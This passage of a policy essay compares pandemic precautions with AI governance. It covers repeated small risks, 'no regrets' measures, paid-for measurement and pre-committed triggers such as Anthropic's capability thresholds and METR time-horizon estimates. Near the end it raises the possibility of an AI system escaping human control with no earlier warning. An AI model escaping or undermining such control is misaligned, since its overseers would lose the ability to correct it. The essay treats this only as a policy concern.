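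Small risks can also add up. Norman and colleagues argue that humanity would probably survive a single exposure to a risk of ruin but cannot survive endless repetitions. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is 37%, and for 500 it is below 1%. The argument is a good reason to take repeated 1% risks seriously, but a much weaker reason to take precautions against a one-in-a-trillion risk, which would take nearly 700 billion exposures to reach a 50% chance of ruin.

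### Policies that need no agreed forecast

Some precautions are worth taking whichever plausible forecast proves right. *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus* (Konyndyk, 2020) called for such a response on 4 February 2020, when no country outside China had yet experienced an outbreak like Wuhan's. Hand washing is an example. Ioannidis and colleagues cite trials from before the pandemic in which it reduced the odds of catching influenza by 38%, so it would have been useful even if Covid had disappeared. For AI, a similar measure might be a requirement to report serious incidents, which would help to prevent ordinary accidents even if no system ever threatened humanity.

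Better measurement also helps people who disagree about a forecast. The random testing that Ioannidis wanted could have shown that the virus was milder than governments feared, or that it was worse than he feared. For AI, longer tests with measured human completion times would help both those who expect rapid progress and those who doubt it. Paying for data, unlike waiting for it, doesn't require a government to postpone other precautions.

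Governments and companies can also commit themselves to act if a specified event occurs. People who put the probability of that event at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both support the commitment, the first group because they expect never to have to carry it out and the second because they expect to need it. If the event happens, a government can cite it as the reason to act instead of relying on a disputed forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, though their essay doesn't propose commitments of this kind.

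A trigger needs an event that people can recognise and an action that follows from it. Public health already had a trigger for diseases that threaten to spread between countries, which was the World Health Organization's power to declare an international emergency. It did so on 30 January 2020, with about 10,000 confirmed cases, weeks before most countries had large outbreaks. But the declaration didn't oblige governments to take any particular action at home, and Britain failed to use most of February to prepare.

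Ferguson and colleagues modelled a policy in which the government would restrict contacts whenever intensive care units began to fill. The trigger for such a policy must allow for delay. If infections double every 3.2 days and new restrictions take two weeks to affect hospital numbers, admissions will grow about 20-fold in the meantime. The government would therefore have to act while hospitals still had very few Covid patients, which is when restrictions are hardest to justify to the public.

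AI developers have set triggers for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy in May 2025 required it to strengthen its safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. The trigger worked in that Anthropic acted before anyone had shown harm. However, Anthropic had chosen the threshold itself, decided what the test results meant and could rewrite the policy.

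By 2026, the most capable systems had become harder to measure against any threshold. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% task time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours. If a company had promised extra safeguards at 40 hours, those estimates could not have settled whether the promise applied. A useful commitment has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Requiring the company to act unless tests rule out the danger will sometimes lead to unnecessary action, but waiting until tests prove the danger lets the company benefit from poor tests.

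Triggers also depend on a warning. In an epidemic, a few hundred cases usually come before a few hundred thousand, but nobody knows whether a minor loss of control over an AI system would come before a catastrophic one. Taleb and colleagues argue that evidence of a rare disaster comes only after it has happened, which may be true of some AI risks, though it is too strong a claim for epidemics. A government that can't count on a warning has to choose its precautions before any trigger is met.
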